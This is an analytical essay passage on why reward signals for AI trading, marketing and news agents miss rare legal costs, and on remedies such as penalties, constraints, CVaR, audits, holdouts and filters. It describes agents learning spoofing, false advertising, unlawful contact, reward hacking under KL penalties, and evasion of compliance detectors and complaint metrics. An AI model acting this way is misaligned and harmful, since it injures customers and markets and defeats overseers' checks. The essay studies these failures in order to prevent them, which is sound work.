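Some methods limit the reward before using it to update the agent. DQN, an early deep RL algorithm for Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and +1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward is larger than one, the agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of its total reward.

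Suppose a designer clips the trading agent's weekly reward at $50,000 in either direction, about the size of an ordinary bad week. Measured against the compliant variant, aggressive trading then looks like this:

| | Without clipping | Clipped at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of quiet weeks | +$1,999 | +$1,999 |
| Average contribution of the rare loss | −$4,999 | −$25 |
| **Average reward per week** | **−$3,000** | **+$1,974** |

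More data can't correct this error. An agent that trained for long enough without clipping would learn that aggressive trading loses money, but with clipping, more training would strengthen its estimate that aggressive trading is profitable. Any clipping limit below about $4 million would produce the same error.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes Pop-Art, a method that keeps adjusting the scale of the training targets instead of cutting off rewards. A loss 5,000 times as large as a weekly gain stays 5,000 times as large after rescaling, so Pop-Art avoids the error in the table.

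Rescaling rewards within small groups limits how strongly an extreme loss can influence training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that in a group of G responses, no normalised reward can exceed √(G − 1) in size, however extreme the original was.

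In a hypothetical group of eight simulated weeks, four are aggressive and four are compliant. If nothing goes wrong, each aggressive week scores +1 and each compliant week scores −1. If one aggressive week causes the $10 million loss, that week scores −2.65 and the other seven score about +0.38 each. The loss therefore counts only 2.65 times as much as a $2,000 difference in earnings does in a group without the loss.

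About one group in 500 would contain a loss. The normalised rewards of the aggressive weeks add up to +4 in each of the other 499 groups and to about −1.5 in the group with the loss. Training would therefore favour aggressive trading by about 2,000 to 1.5, even though the data include the loss and nothing was clipped.

Recent improvements to GRPO may make it even less sensitive to rare losses. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the group's average reward with the median because one extreme reward can distort the average. This makes training steadier when extreme rewards are noise, but the median also hardly changes when one week in eight is disastrous.

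### Estimators built for heavy tails

Some statistical estimators are designed for rewards with rare extreme values. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) applies them to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round, the method adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated average and picks the option with the highest sum. The agent's regret is the difference between the total reward expected from always choosing the best option and the total expected from its own choices. The paper proves that if rewards have a finite variance, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Much stricter assumptions about the tail would not improve that rate.

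Their simplest estimator is the truncated mean. It counts the reward from round t as zero if its size exceeds

√(u × t / ln(1/δ))

where u is an upper limit on the average squared reward and δ is the accepted chance of error. Discarding extreme values introduces a small bias but makes the estimate much steadier.

In the trading example, with δ at 5%, the cut-off in week 100 is about $1.3 million, so the estimator would discard the $10 million loss. It would start keeping losses of that size only from about week 5,990, and by then the operator has a 95% chance of having already seen one. The full bandit method uses a smaller δ as time goes on, which lengthens the wait.

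The median-of-means estimator divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. With δ at 5%, there would be 24 blocks. A single loss changes the average of only one block, so it has little or no effect on the median. The estimate counts against aggressive trading only when about half the blocks contain a loss, and the chance of that would reach 50% after roughly 33,000 weeks, or 640 years.

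Neither result contradicts the proofs, because the guarantees are very loose for a loss this rare. After 100 weeks, the truncated mean is guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, to overstate the true average by no more than about $155,000 a week. An estimate of +$2,000 overstates the true average of −$3,000 by $5,000, which is well within that margin. An operator who reads the estimate and ignores the margin will choose the wrong variant.

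The guarantee on regret is just as loose. For these two variants, it limits regret to about $533 million times the natural logarithm of the number of weeks. After 6,000 weeks the limit is $4.6 billion, but an operator who chose the aggressive variant every week would have lost only $18 million on average. The guarantee rules out always choosing the aggressive variant only after about 2.6 million weeks.

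A better estimator won't solve this. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) restates a proof that no estimator can improve on the median of means by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The operator also has to know u to use the truncated mean, and here u depends almost entirely on the size and probability of the loss the operator is trying to learn about.

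Some newer methods use extreme losses instead of discarding them. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) fit a curve to the losses above a threshold and use it to estimate larger ones during training. They tested this on hedging, where an agent trades to offset the risk of a financial position. Their agents behaved much like ordinary risk-averse agents in normal markets but lost less in extreme ones. The method needs some fairly large losses to extrapolate from, and the aggressive variant produces none between those of an ordinary week and $10 million.

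*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette, 2026) gives extra weight to rare attempts that earn a high reward. This helps when a person can sample many answers and keep the best, but it would not help an agent learn from a rare loss.

### When the objective leaves something out

Clipping and truncation matter only if the loss reaches the score, and the objective may leave the cost out entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising such an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. Their model makes four main assumptions:

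- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The agent's objective mentions only some of these attributes.
- Resources are limited, so at some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- The agent eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go.

If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits falls to its minimum. This isn't always bad for the person, because the gains could outweigh the losses. Roughly, the main theorem shows that the person ends up worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the objective includes, if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The lower that attribute can fall, the worse the outcome can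 be.

They illustrate the model with a content-recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, the total value is 16. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four values are 5. It then keeps raising revenue and engagement until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

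The agent's score keeps rising after the total has peaked, so an operator cannot detect the peak from the score. An operator who stopped optimising early would have gained from the same objective.

The assumption of limited resources needs the most care when applied to trading, outreach and publishing agents. A sales agent may still have honest ways to sell more, such as answering questions faster, and until it runs out of them its score can rise without extra legal risk. The theorem describes the eventual outcome but gives no timescale. The model also contains no random events, so it covers a steady loss of customers' trust better than a rare lawsuit. An operator can lose no more than its assets, although the harm to other people may have no such limit.

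Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who regularly updates the objective can avoid the harm if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. But the person in their model can see the current state of every attribute. An operator who learns of a violation four years later can't make the necessary updates in time.

### Does staying close to the original policy help?

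Penalties for drifting from the original model, such as the one in AdLlama's objective, usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, this is the sum of

P × ln(P / Q)

over all outcomes. The hope is that a policy close to the original one can't go badly wrong.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this hope can fail. The paper splits the recorded reward into true value and error. If the recorded reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while barely drifting from the original, by making extremely high rewards slightly more common. When the extreme rewards come from error, the true value need not improve at all.

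Suppose the original policy's rewards follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2, so they average 2. The table shows two policies that make high rewards more common. It also gives the chi-squared divergence, an alternative measure of drift that sums (P − Q)² / Q.

| Reward that becomes more common | Original chance | New chance | Average reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
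|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.96 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 4.00 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

Both policies roughly double the average reward, but the more extreme one has a KL divergence about 44 times smaller. The chi-squared divergence stays near 1 for both. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that chi-squared penalties often prevented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) better than KL penalties did. But with a tail index of 1.2, as in the earlier example of varying losses, the chi-squared divergence would also shrink towards zero.

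The result of Kwa and colleagues doesn't apply directly to an unrecorded cost. If S is the recorded reward and C is the unrecorded cost, the true value is S − C and the error is C. A click-through rate can't exceed 100%, so an advertising agent scored on it doesn't have a heavy-tailed score, even if its legal costs are heavy-tailed. With a light-tailed score, a small drift can raise the average score only slightly. Kwa and colleagues also prove a theorem about selecting outcomes with high scores, but it requires the error to be independent of the true value, and here the true value falls by a dollar for every dollar of C.

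They mention that a reward could be light-tailed while its error and the true value are both heavy-tailed, but they call this unusual and don't expect it in practice. It is the natural case when the reward omits a legal cost. Their experiments found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which they take as a strong sign that the error is light-tailed too. But a cost that never enters the score can't affect the distribution of scores, so the same test would give no information about legal losses.

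A small drift doesn't guarantee a small cost either. Their theorem about drift holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, so if C is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies with almost no drift have an enormous expected cost. C doesn't affect the optimiser's score, so it neither draws the optimiser towards these policies nor keeps it away. But the optimiser will move towards them if the behaviour that raises S also makes a large loss more likely.

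Suppose training raises the weekly chance of a $10 million loss from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss rises from $500 to $5,000 a week, but this change alone requires a KL divergence of only 0.0007. Changing a 50–50 choice to 60–40 has a divergence about 29 times as large. The full KL penalty is usually larger because the agent's everyday behaviour changes too, but that part of the penalty depends on how unusual the new behaviour is, regardless of how much money it might lose.

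For example, if the original model wrote "from your home" in one air-purifier advertisement in ten, always including the phrase would add about 2.3 to the KL divergence. Always including "free delivery" would add the same amount if the original model wrote it equally often, even if delivery really was free and the claim about homes was false.

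## Can the missing costs be put back into the objective?

An operator can subtract a penalty from its agent's score when the agent takes a risky action, forbid the action, or leave the score alone and limit what the agent can do. Setting a penalty requires an estimate of the eventual loss, whereas a ban requires only a way to recognise the action. Calls to people who never consented are easy to recognise, but deceptive trading orders are much harder.

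### Charging the expected loss in advance

The most direct remedy is to subtract an estimate of the missing cost from the score. Let p̂ be the estimated chance that an action leads to a loss, and L̂ the estimated size of that loss. Whenever the agent takes the action, the operator records

S − p̂ × L̂

The aggressive trading variant from the last two sections earns an extra $2,000 a week and has a 1 in 2,000 chance each week of losing $10 million. The correct charge for each aggressive week is the expected loss of $5,000, which lowers the score to its true value of −$3,000. The charge is deducted immediately, so the operator doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. It is also below the $50,000 clipping limit, so it counts in full, while the actual loss would be clipped.

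But a tenfold error in the probability reverses the choice, in either direction:

| True weekly chance of the loss | Estimated chance | Charge | Score after the charge | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $500 | +$1,500 | −$3,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 | +$1,500 |

An operator that misjudges the risk can keep a strategy that loses money on average or give up one that makes money. Errors large enough to cause this are likely, because the earlier estimates of the chance of detection ranged from 0.3% to 33%, depending on the kind of violation.

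The size of the loss is also uncertain, and any estimate of it should include reputational costs. *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (Cooter, 2000) gives the example of a court that orders a negligent business to pay $100. People who hear about the judgment boycott the business, which costs it another $25. The charge for that business's agent should be based on the total of $125.

An insurer's quote could replace the operator's own estimate, since a premium roughly reflects the expected loss plus the insurer's costs and profit. However, Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that some participants compared AI with cybersecurity, where insurance seems not to have led companies to improve their security. It's unclear whether insurers will get good enough data on AI to do better.

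The operator also has to detect an action to charge for it. If a detector catches 80% of aggressive weeks and misses the rest at random, raising the charge from $5,000 to $6,250 restores the average charge per aggressive week to the correct $5,000. But if the agent finds a form of aggressive trading that the detector always misses, raising the charge has no effect on that trading.

### Is a legal penalty a price?

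Even a correctly estimated charge lets the agent break the law whenever the profit exceeds the charge. Some economists accept this in principle. *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* attributes to Becker the argument that society should not deter every violation, even if enforcement were free, because the offender sometimes gains more than the victim loses. For example, a delivery driver who parks illegally for five minutes might save £50 of time and cost other people £5.

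Even on this view, the operator's charge would usually be too low, because it reflects what the operator expects to pay and not the harm to other people. Suppose a trading agent gains $200,000 by manipulating closing prices and costs savers $900,000. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a penalty made the expected penalty about $110,000, so the agent would manipulate prices even though the harm is far larger than the gain.

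Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A parking fee is a price, and a fine for blocking an ambulance entrance is a sanction. If the fee rises by 10%, some drivers will park for less time. Raising the fine by 10% changes little, because most drivers already keep the entrance clear.

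Cooter argues that prices work better when lawmakers can measure the harm an activity does, and sanctions work better when lawmakers know how people should behave but can't easily measure the harm from misbehaviour. An agent's operator is usually in the second position. It can't tell whether spoofing has a 1 in 2,000 or a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending in a penalty, but it knows that spoofing is illegal.

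Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, also argues that penalties are not prices. He concedes that some penalties can easily look like prices, but he rejects the argument that, because both attach costs to actions, the two are equivalent in practice.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extend the view of law as an obligation to cover software. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for would benefit. Without such limits, they argue, an agent resembles the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of what it might do to him. He breaks the law whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, and a charge of p̂ × L̂ would train an agent to do the same.

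The alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described people who accept a rule as a guide to their conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designers can make an agent behave as if it accepted rules in this way, though they don't claim that software can hold such an attitude.

People often obey rules for reasons other than the expected penalties. Cooter describes how smoking almost disappeared from American airports after signs went up prohibiting it, although officials apparently never enforced the ban. Some people had accepted the rule, and others could expect complaints from fellow travellers. An agent trained only on sales has neither reason to obey unless someone builds one in.

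A charge creates a more practical problem under company law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that directors breach their duty of good faith if they intentionally cause a company to break the law. A director who approves a reward function with a $5,000 charge for each week of spoofing has put in writing the price at which the company is willing to spoof. A prosecutor could use that document as evidence of intent.

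The proposal for law-following agents goes well beyond reward design. It would place legal duties on the software itself, without giving it the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado's critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for AI agents used by government, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They are unsure what the law should require of private firms in advance, but suggest that it could at least make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow.

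### Forbidding the action

An operator can adopt the same principle without any change in the law. Let V be the number of prohibited actions the agent takes. The operator looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[S] subject to E[V] ≤ d

where d is the number of violations it will tolerate. Setting d to zero forbids the action at any profit.

One common training method uses a charge, λ, to enforce the constraint, but lets the algorithm find the right size. After each round of training,

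new λ = old λ + η × (V − d)

where η sets the speed of adjustment and λ never falls below zero. Suppose d is zero and each aggressive week adds $100 to λ. After 21 aggressive weeks, λ is $2,100, which is more than the $2,000 that aggressive trading earns, so honest trading now scores higher. If aggressive trading later becomes worth $8,000 a week, λ rises until it exceeds that too. An agent that faced a fixed charge of $5,000 would go back to trading aggressively.

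The operator doesn't have to estimate the chance or size of a fine, but the agent keeps breaking the rule while λ rises, so this training should be done in a simulator. A filter that removes prohibited actions before the agent chooses avoids these violations. Byrd's reranking makes suspicious actions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Can an agent follow a vague rule?

Constraints need a clear definition of V, and many laws don't supply one. Byrd notes that financial regulations often refer to intent and require interpretation. For example, a programmer can easily forbid an agent to cancel orders, but can't easily forbid it to place orders that it intends to cancel.

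O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this objection assumes programmers must translate each law into code. Current language models can read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, and future agents could check for changes in the law and consult lawyers about hard cases. Lawfare adds that laws are usually more precise than moral principles, and that courts can settle disputes about what a law means.

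This reply works better for language models than for agents like Byrd's, which couldn't read a statute and would need a separate program to review their trades. Even a language model that understands a rule may break it. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, most models that committed violations later judged the great majority of those violations unethical, and telling sales agents to be truthful did not prevent false claims.

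The agent also needs a way to decide unclear cases. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude ways of winning that have nothing to do with legality, such as hiding evidence or bribing a judge.

Before the Old Navy decision in April 2025, an agent deciding whether to send an email with the subject line "50% off ends tonight" would have had to predict how Washington's Supreme Court would read the state's email law, a question on which the judges later disagreed. If the agent put the chance that a false deadline was illegal at 40%, a rule against actions that are probably illegal would have allowed the email, while a rule against anything with more than a 10% chance of being illegal would have blocked it.

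The stricter rule would also block many lawful emails. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents should probably be allowed to take some actions that might turn out to be unlawful, and warn that obeying every law could be too burdensome. But deciding how likely a violation must be before the rule blocks an action requires some of the estimation that a constraint was supposed to avoid.

An operator can sometimes avoid the legal question by adopting a stricter rule that is easier to apply. A shop that requires true subject lines doesn't need to predict how a court will read the statute. In the earlier example, that rule would reduce the open rate from 24% to 18%.

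### Averaging the worst outcomes

A risk-averse objective gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% of weeks. Suppose two trading agents have these results over 20 equally likely weeks:

| Agent | Result in 18 weeks | Other two weeks | Average | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +$3,000 | −$2,000 and −$2,000 | $2,500 | −$2,000 |
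| Bold | +$5,000 | −$10,000 and −$20,000 | $3,000 | −$15,000 |

The bold agent has the higher average, but an operator that maximises CVaR would choose the cautious one.

CVaR would also reject the aggressive variant if the operator knew the true risk. Relative to the compliant variant, the worst 5% of its weeks average −$98,000, because one in a hundred of those weeks includes the $10 million loss. But an operator that has seen only 100 weeks, all without the loss, would calculate +$2,000, since every week in the sample earned that much extra. The operator could add a hypothetical $10 million loss to the data, but it would then have to choose a probability for it, as it would for a charge.

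CVaR could even encourage manipulation. Suppose an honest strategy loses an average of $30,000 in its worst 5% of weeks because the market moves against it, while a spoofing strategy makes small, steady profits and loses an average of only $2,000 in its own worst 5%. If no penalty has appeared in the data, spoofing looks much safer by CVaR.

Even with the right probabilities, maximising CVaR can make an operator give up profit. If aggressive trading earned an extra $10,000 a week, it would leave the operator $5,000 a week better off on average, but the CVaR of its worst 5% of weeks would still be about −$90,000, so an operator that maximised CVaR would forgo it. This may be sensible for a firm that a $10 million loss would bankrupt, but it is expensive for one that could absorb the loss.

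### Signals that arrive early

Complaints and other warnings arrive much sooner than lawsuits, so they are easier to include in a score. Google tells senders to keep the share of their Gmail messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%. A firm could adopt the same limits for its outreach agent.

If the agent sends 100,000 sales emails and 300 people report them, the complaint rate is 0.3%. If it also sends 200,000 receipts and delivery notices that nobody reports, the rate falls to 0.1%, but the same 300 people are still annoyed. The rate can also fall as the sender's reputation gets worse, because Google calculates it from messages that reached the inbox, and people rarely see messages that Gmail has sent to the spam folder.

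Unsubscribes have a similar weakness. An agent might switch from sending five emails to each of 10,000 customers to sending one email to each of 50,000 strangers. Fewer people may be irritated enough to unsubscribe, but if the strangers are in Canada and haven't consented, the number of unlawful emails rises from zero to 50,000.

A publisher could subtract points from the agent's score for every correction it has to publish. The agent could then learn to write about people who are unlikely to complain, or to replace false statements with insinuations. An unfounded sentence such as "Questions remain about the treasurer" gives an editor nothing definite to correct.

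Compliance flags in trading can fail in the same way. Byrd cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues that trained a spoofing program and a detector against each other. The spoofer learned to disguise its orders as ordinary market making. A firm that trains an agent to avoid flags may unintentionally get the same result.

These signals are most informative when nobody uses them to train or select the agent. An operator can keep some out of the score and use them only to decide when to investigate. But if the operator repeatedly replaces prompts that draw complaints, it is selecting for few complaints even though complaints are not in the score.

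Random audits are harder to game. Suppose a person checks 200 of the agent's emails each month against the firm's consent records and the facts about its products. If 2% of emails break a rule, the person has a 98% chance of finding at least one violation. At three minutes per email, the audit takes ten hours a month. Violations are far more common than lawsuits, so measuring them doesn't take centuries of data.

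### Measuring for longer

Some costs appear only after people change their habits. To measure these costs, an operator can leave a random set of people, called a holdout group, out of a change for months and compare them with everyone else. In a 2015 paper, Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google described a related method for measuring how search users learn to ignore ads. Two groups see different ads for a while, and then both see the same ones. Any remaining difference in their clicks shows what they learned in the first period. Google used the findings when it halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

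An outreach operator could use a simpler version. Suppose it leaves 5,000 randomly chosen customers out of its agent's campaign for a year. The table shows average spending per customer:

| Quarter | Emailed customers | Holdout group |
|---|---|---|
| First | $21.00 | $20.00 |
| Second | $20.50 | $20.00 |
| Third | $19.50 | $20.00 |
| Fourth | $19.00 | $20.00 |
| Whole year | $80.00 | $80.00 |

After three months, the campaign seems to bring in an extra $1 per customer, but over the year it brings in nothing extra because customers gradually tire of the emails. If the operator would otherwise have judged the agent by its first quarter, the holdout corrects a large error and costs little legitimate revenue.

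Later work by the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang tries to shorten the wait by combining several early outcomes into a "surrogate index" that predicts a late one. For a job-training programme in California, they could estimate the nine-year effect on employment from the first year and a half of data. The method assumes that an intervention affects the late outcome only through the early ones. This is plausible when customers gradually lose interest, but a court ruling on a subject line can make a campaign expensive without any earlier change in sales.

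Holdout groups also fail to measure most of the costs of harming strangers. A person defamed by an article may not be a reader in either group, and a class action costs the company money without changing one group's spending more than the other's. A spoofer's orders affect everyone in the market, so the firm can't keep some traders unaffected as a comparison group.

Another option is to delay the reward until people have had time to bring claims. If the delay were four years, the period for suing over an unlawful call in the United States, an agent would be learning from decisions it made four years earlier. A clawback, which takes back a reward after a loss appears, works better for people than for software, because software has no bonus to lose and the operator can only retrain or replace it. A firm could, however, hold back 40% of its software vendor's $100,000 fee for four years and use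 the money to pay any claims. The vendor would then have $40,000 at stake even if it had few other assets.

### Stopping unlawful contact

The best remedy for unlawful contact is to stop the agent from choosing its own recipients. The operator gives the agent a list of people it may lawfully contact, and a separate program blocks messages to anyone else. The program needs a record of where each person lives, what they consented to and whether they have since opted out, but it doesn't need to estimate the chance of a lawsuit.

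In the earlier campaign, a voice agent made $45,000 by calling 50,000 people who had not consented. A filter that allowed calls only to people with recorded consent would have stopped all of these calls and removed the whole profit, none of which was legitimate. The filter would cost the firm legitimate profit only if the firm's consent records were incomplete. If another 500 people had consented but the firm had lost their forms, leaving them out would cost about $450 at the same sales rate.

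The filter has to control every way the agent can send a message. As Willison pointed out after the AI Village emails, an agent with a web browser can open a new email account. Recognising opt-outs in free text takes some judgement, but mistaking a reply such as "not now, thanks" for a refusal loses the firm only one possible sale.

### Limiting manipulation

Manipulation is harder to prevent by removing actions, because honest traders need the same actions. Byrd's restricted agent, which couldn't place a deceptive bid, earned about a fifth less than his fixed honest strategy. That difference is only a rough guide to the cost of the restriction, because the restricted agent learned its strategy and Byrd wrote the honest one. The restriction also doesn't prevent other kinds of manipulation. The agent in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment pushed up prices just by buying and selling.

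A less severe restriction would make large orders stay in the book for at least ten seconds. A spoofer would then run a greater risk of having to buy shares it doesn't want. But if bad news arrives and the price falls by five cents, an honest market maker with a bid for 5,000 shares could lose $250 before it can cancel. It would probably place smaller bids or demand a better price.

People cannot approve each order from an agent that trades in milliseconds. A private investor could approve each order from an agent that trades twice a week, but could still miss a harmful sequence by looking at orders one at a time. A firm with a fast agent can have people approve the strategy, review whole sequences in the order log and stop the agent if they find a problem. AFM likewise considers built-in safeguards and continued human oversight necessary to keep models from drifting into profitable but illegal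 strategies.

No single remedy seems sufficient. A market-making agent probably needs limits on its orders, tests in which other simulated traders can't see those orders, and reviewers whose findings don't feed into training. A penalty based on a spoofing detector can help, but the detector shouldn't also be the only evidence that the agent has stopped spoofing.

### Preventing false claims

The right remedy for false claims depends on whether the operator already knows the facts. A shop that knows them can require every factual claim in an advertisement to match an approved list. For the air purifier described earlier, the list would contain the result from the test chamber but nothing about homes. The agent would have to use the true advertisement, which got half as many clicks as the false one. It would also lose some harmless phrases that are not on the list.

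Checking individual statements doesn't catch everything, so an operator might score the agent on the listener's beliefs, as Abdulhai and colleagues do. They show why measuring how much a conversation changes those beliefs isn't enough. If a buyer wrongly expects a garage and an honest seller corrects her, her beliefs change a great deal but become more accurate. A reward that penalised all large changes would discourage the correction, while one based on the gap between her beliefs and the truth would not.

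News publishers often don't have a complete list of facts, so they need a person to approve the riskiest stories. Suppose an agent writes 200 stories a day, 12 of which accuse a named person or company of wrongdoing. An editor who spends 15 minutes on each of those 12 needs three hours. Those stories appear later, and the publisher may lose some readers to a faster competitor, but the other 188 appear at once. Insinuations are the hardest to sort, because a program that looks for explicit accusations may miss them.

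An editor who sees hundreds of accurate stories in a row may stop reading carefully. The publisher can test for this by adding a few stories with known errors to the queue, counting how many the editor catches, and making sure none are published. Approval also changes the publisher's legal position. If the editor approves an accusation knowing it is false, an American plaintiff can point to a person whose state of mind can prove actual malice.
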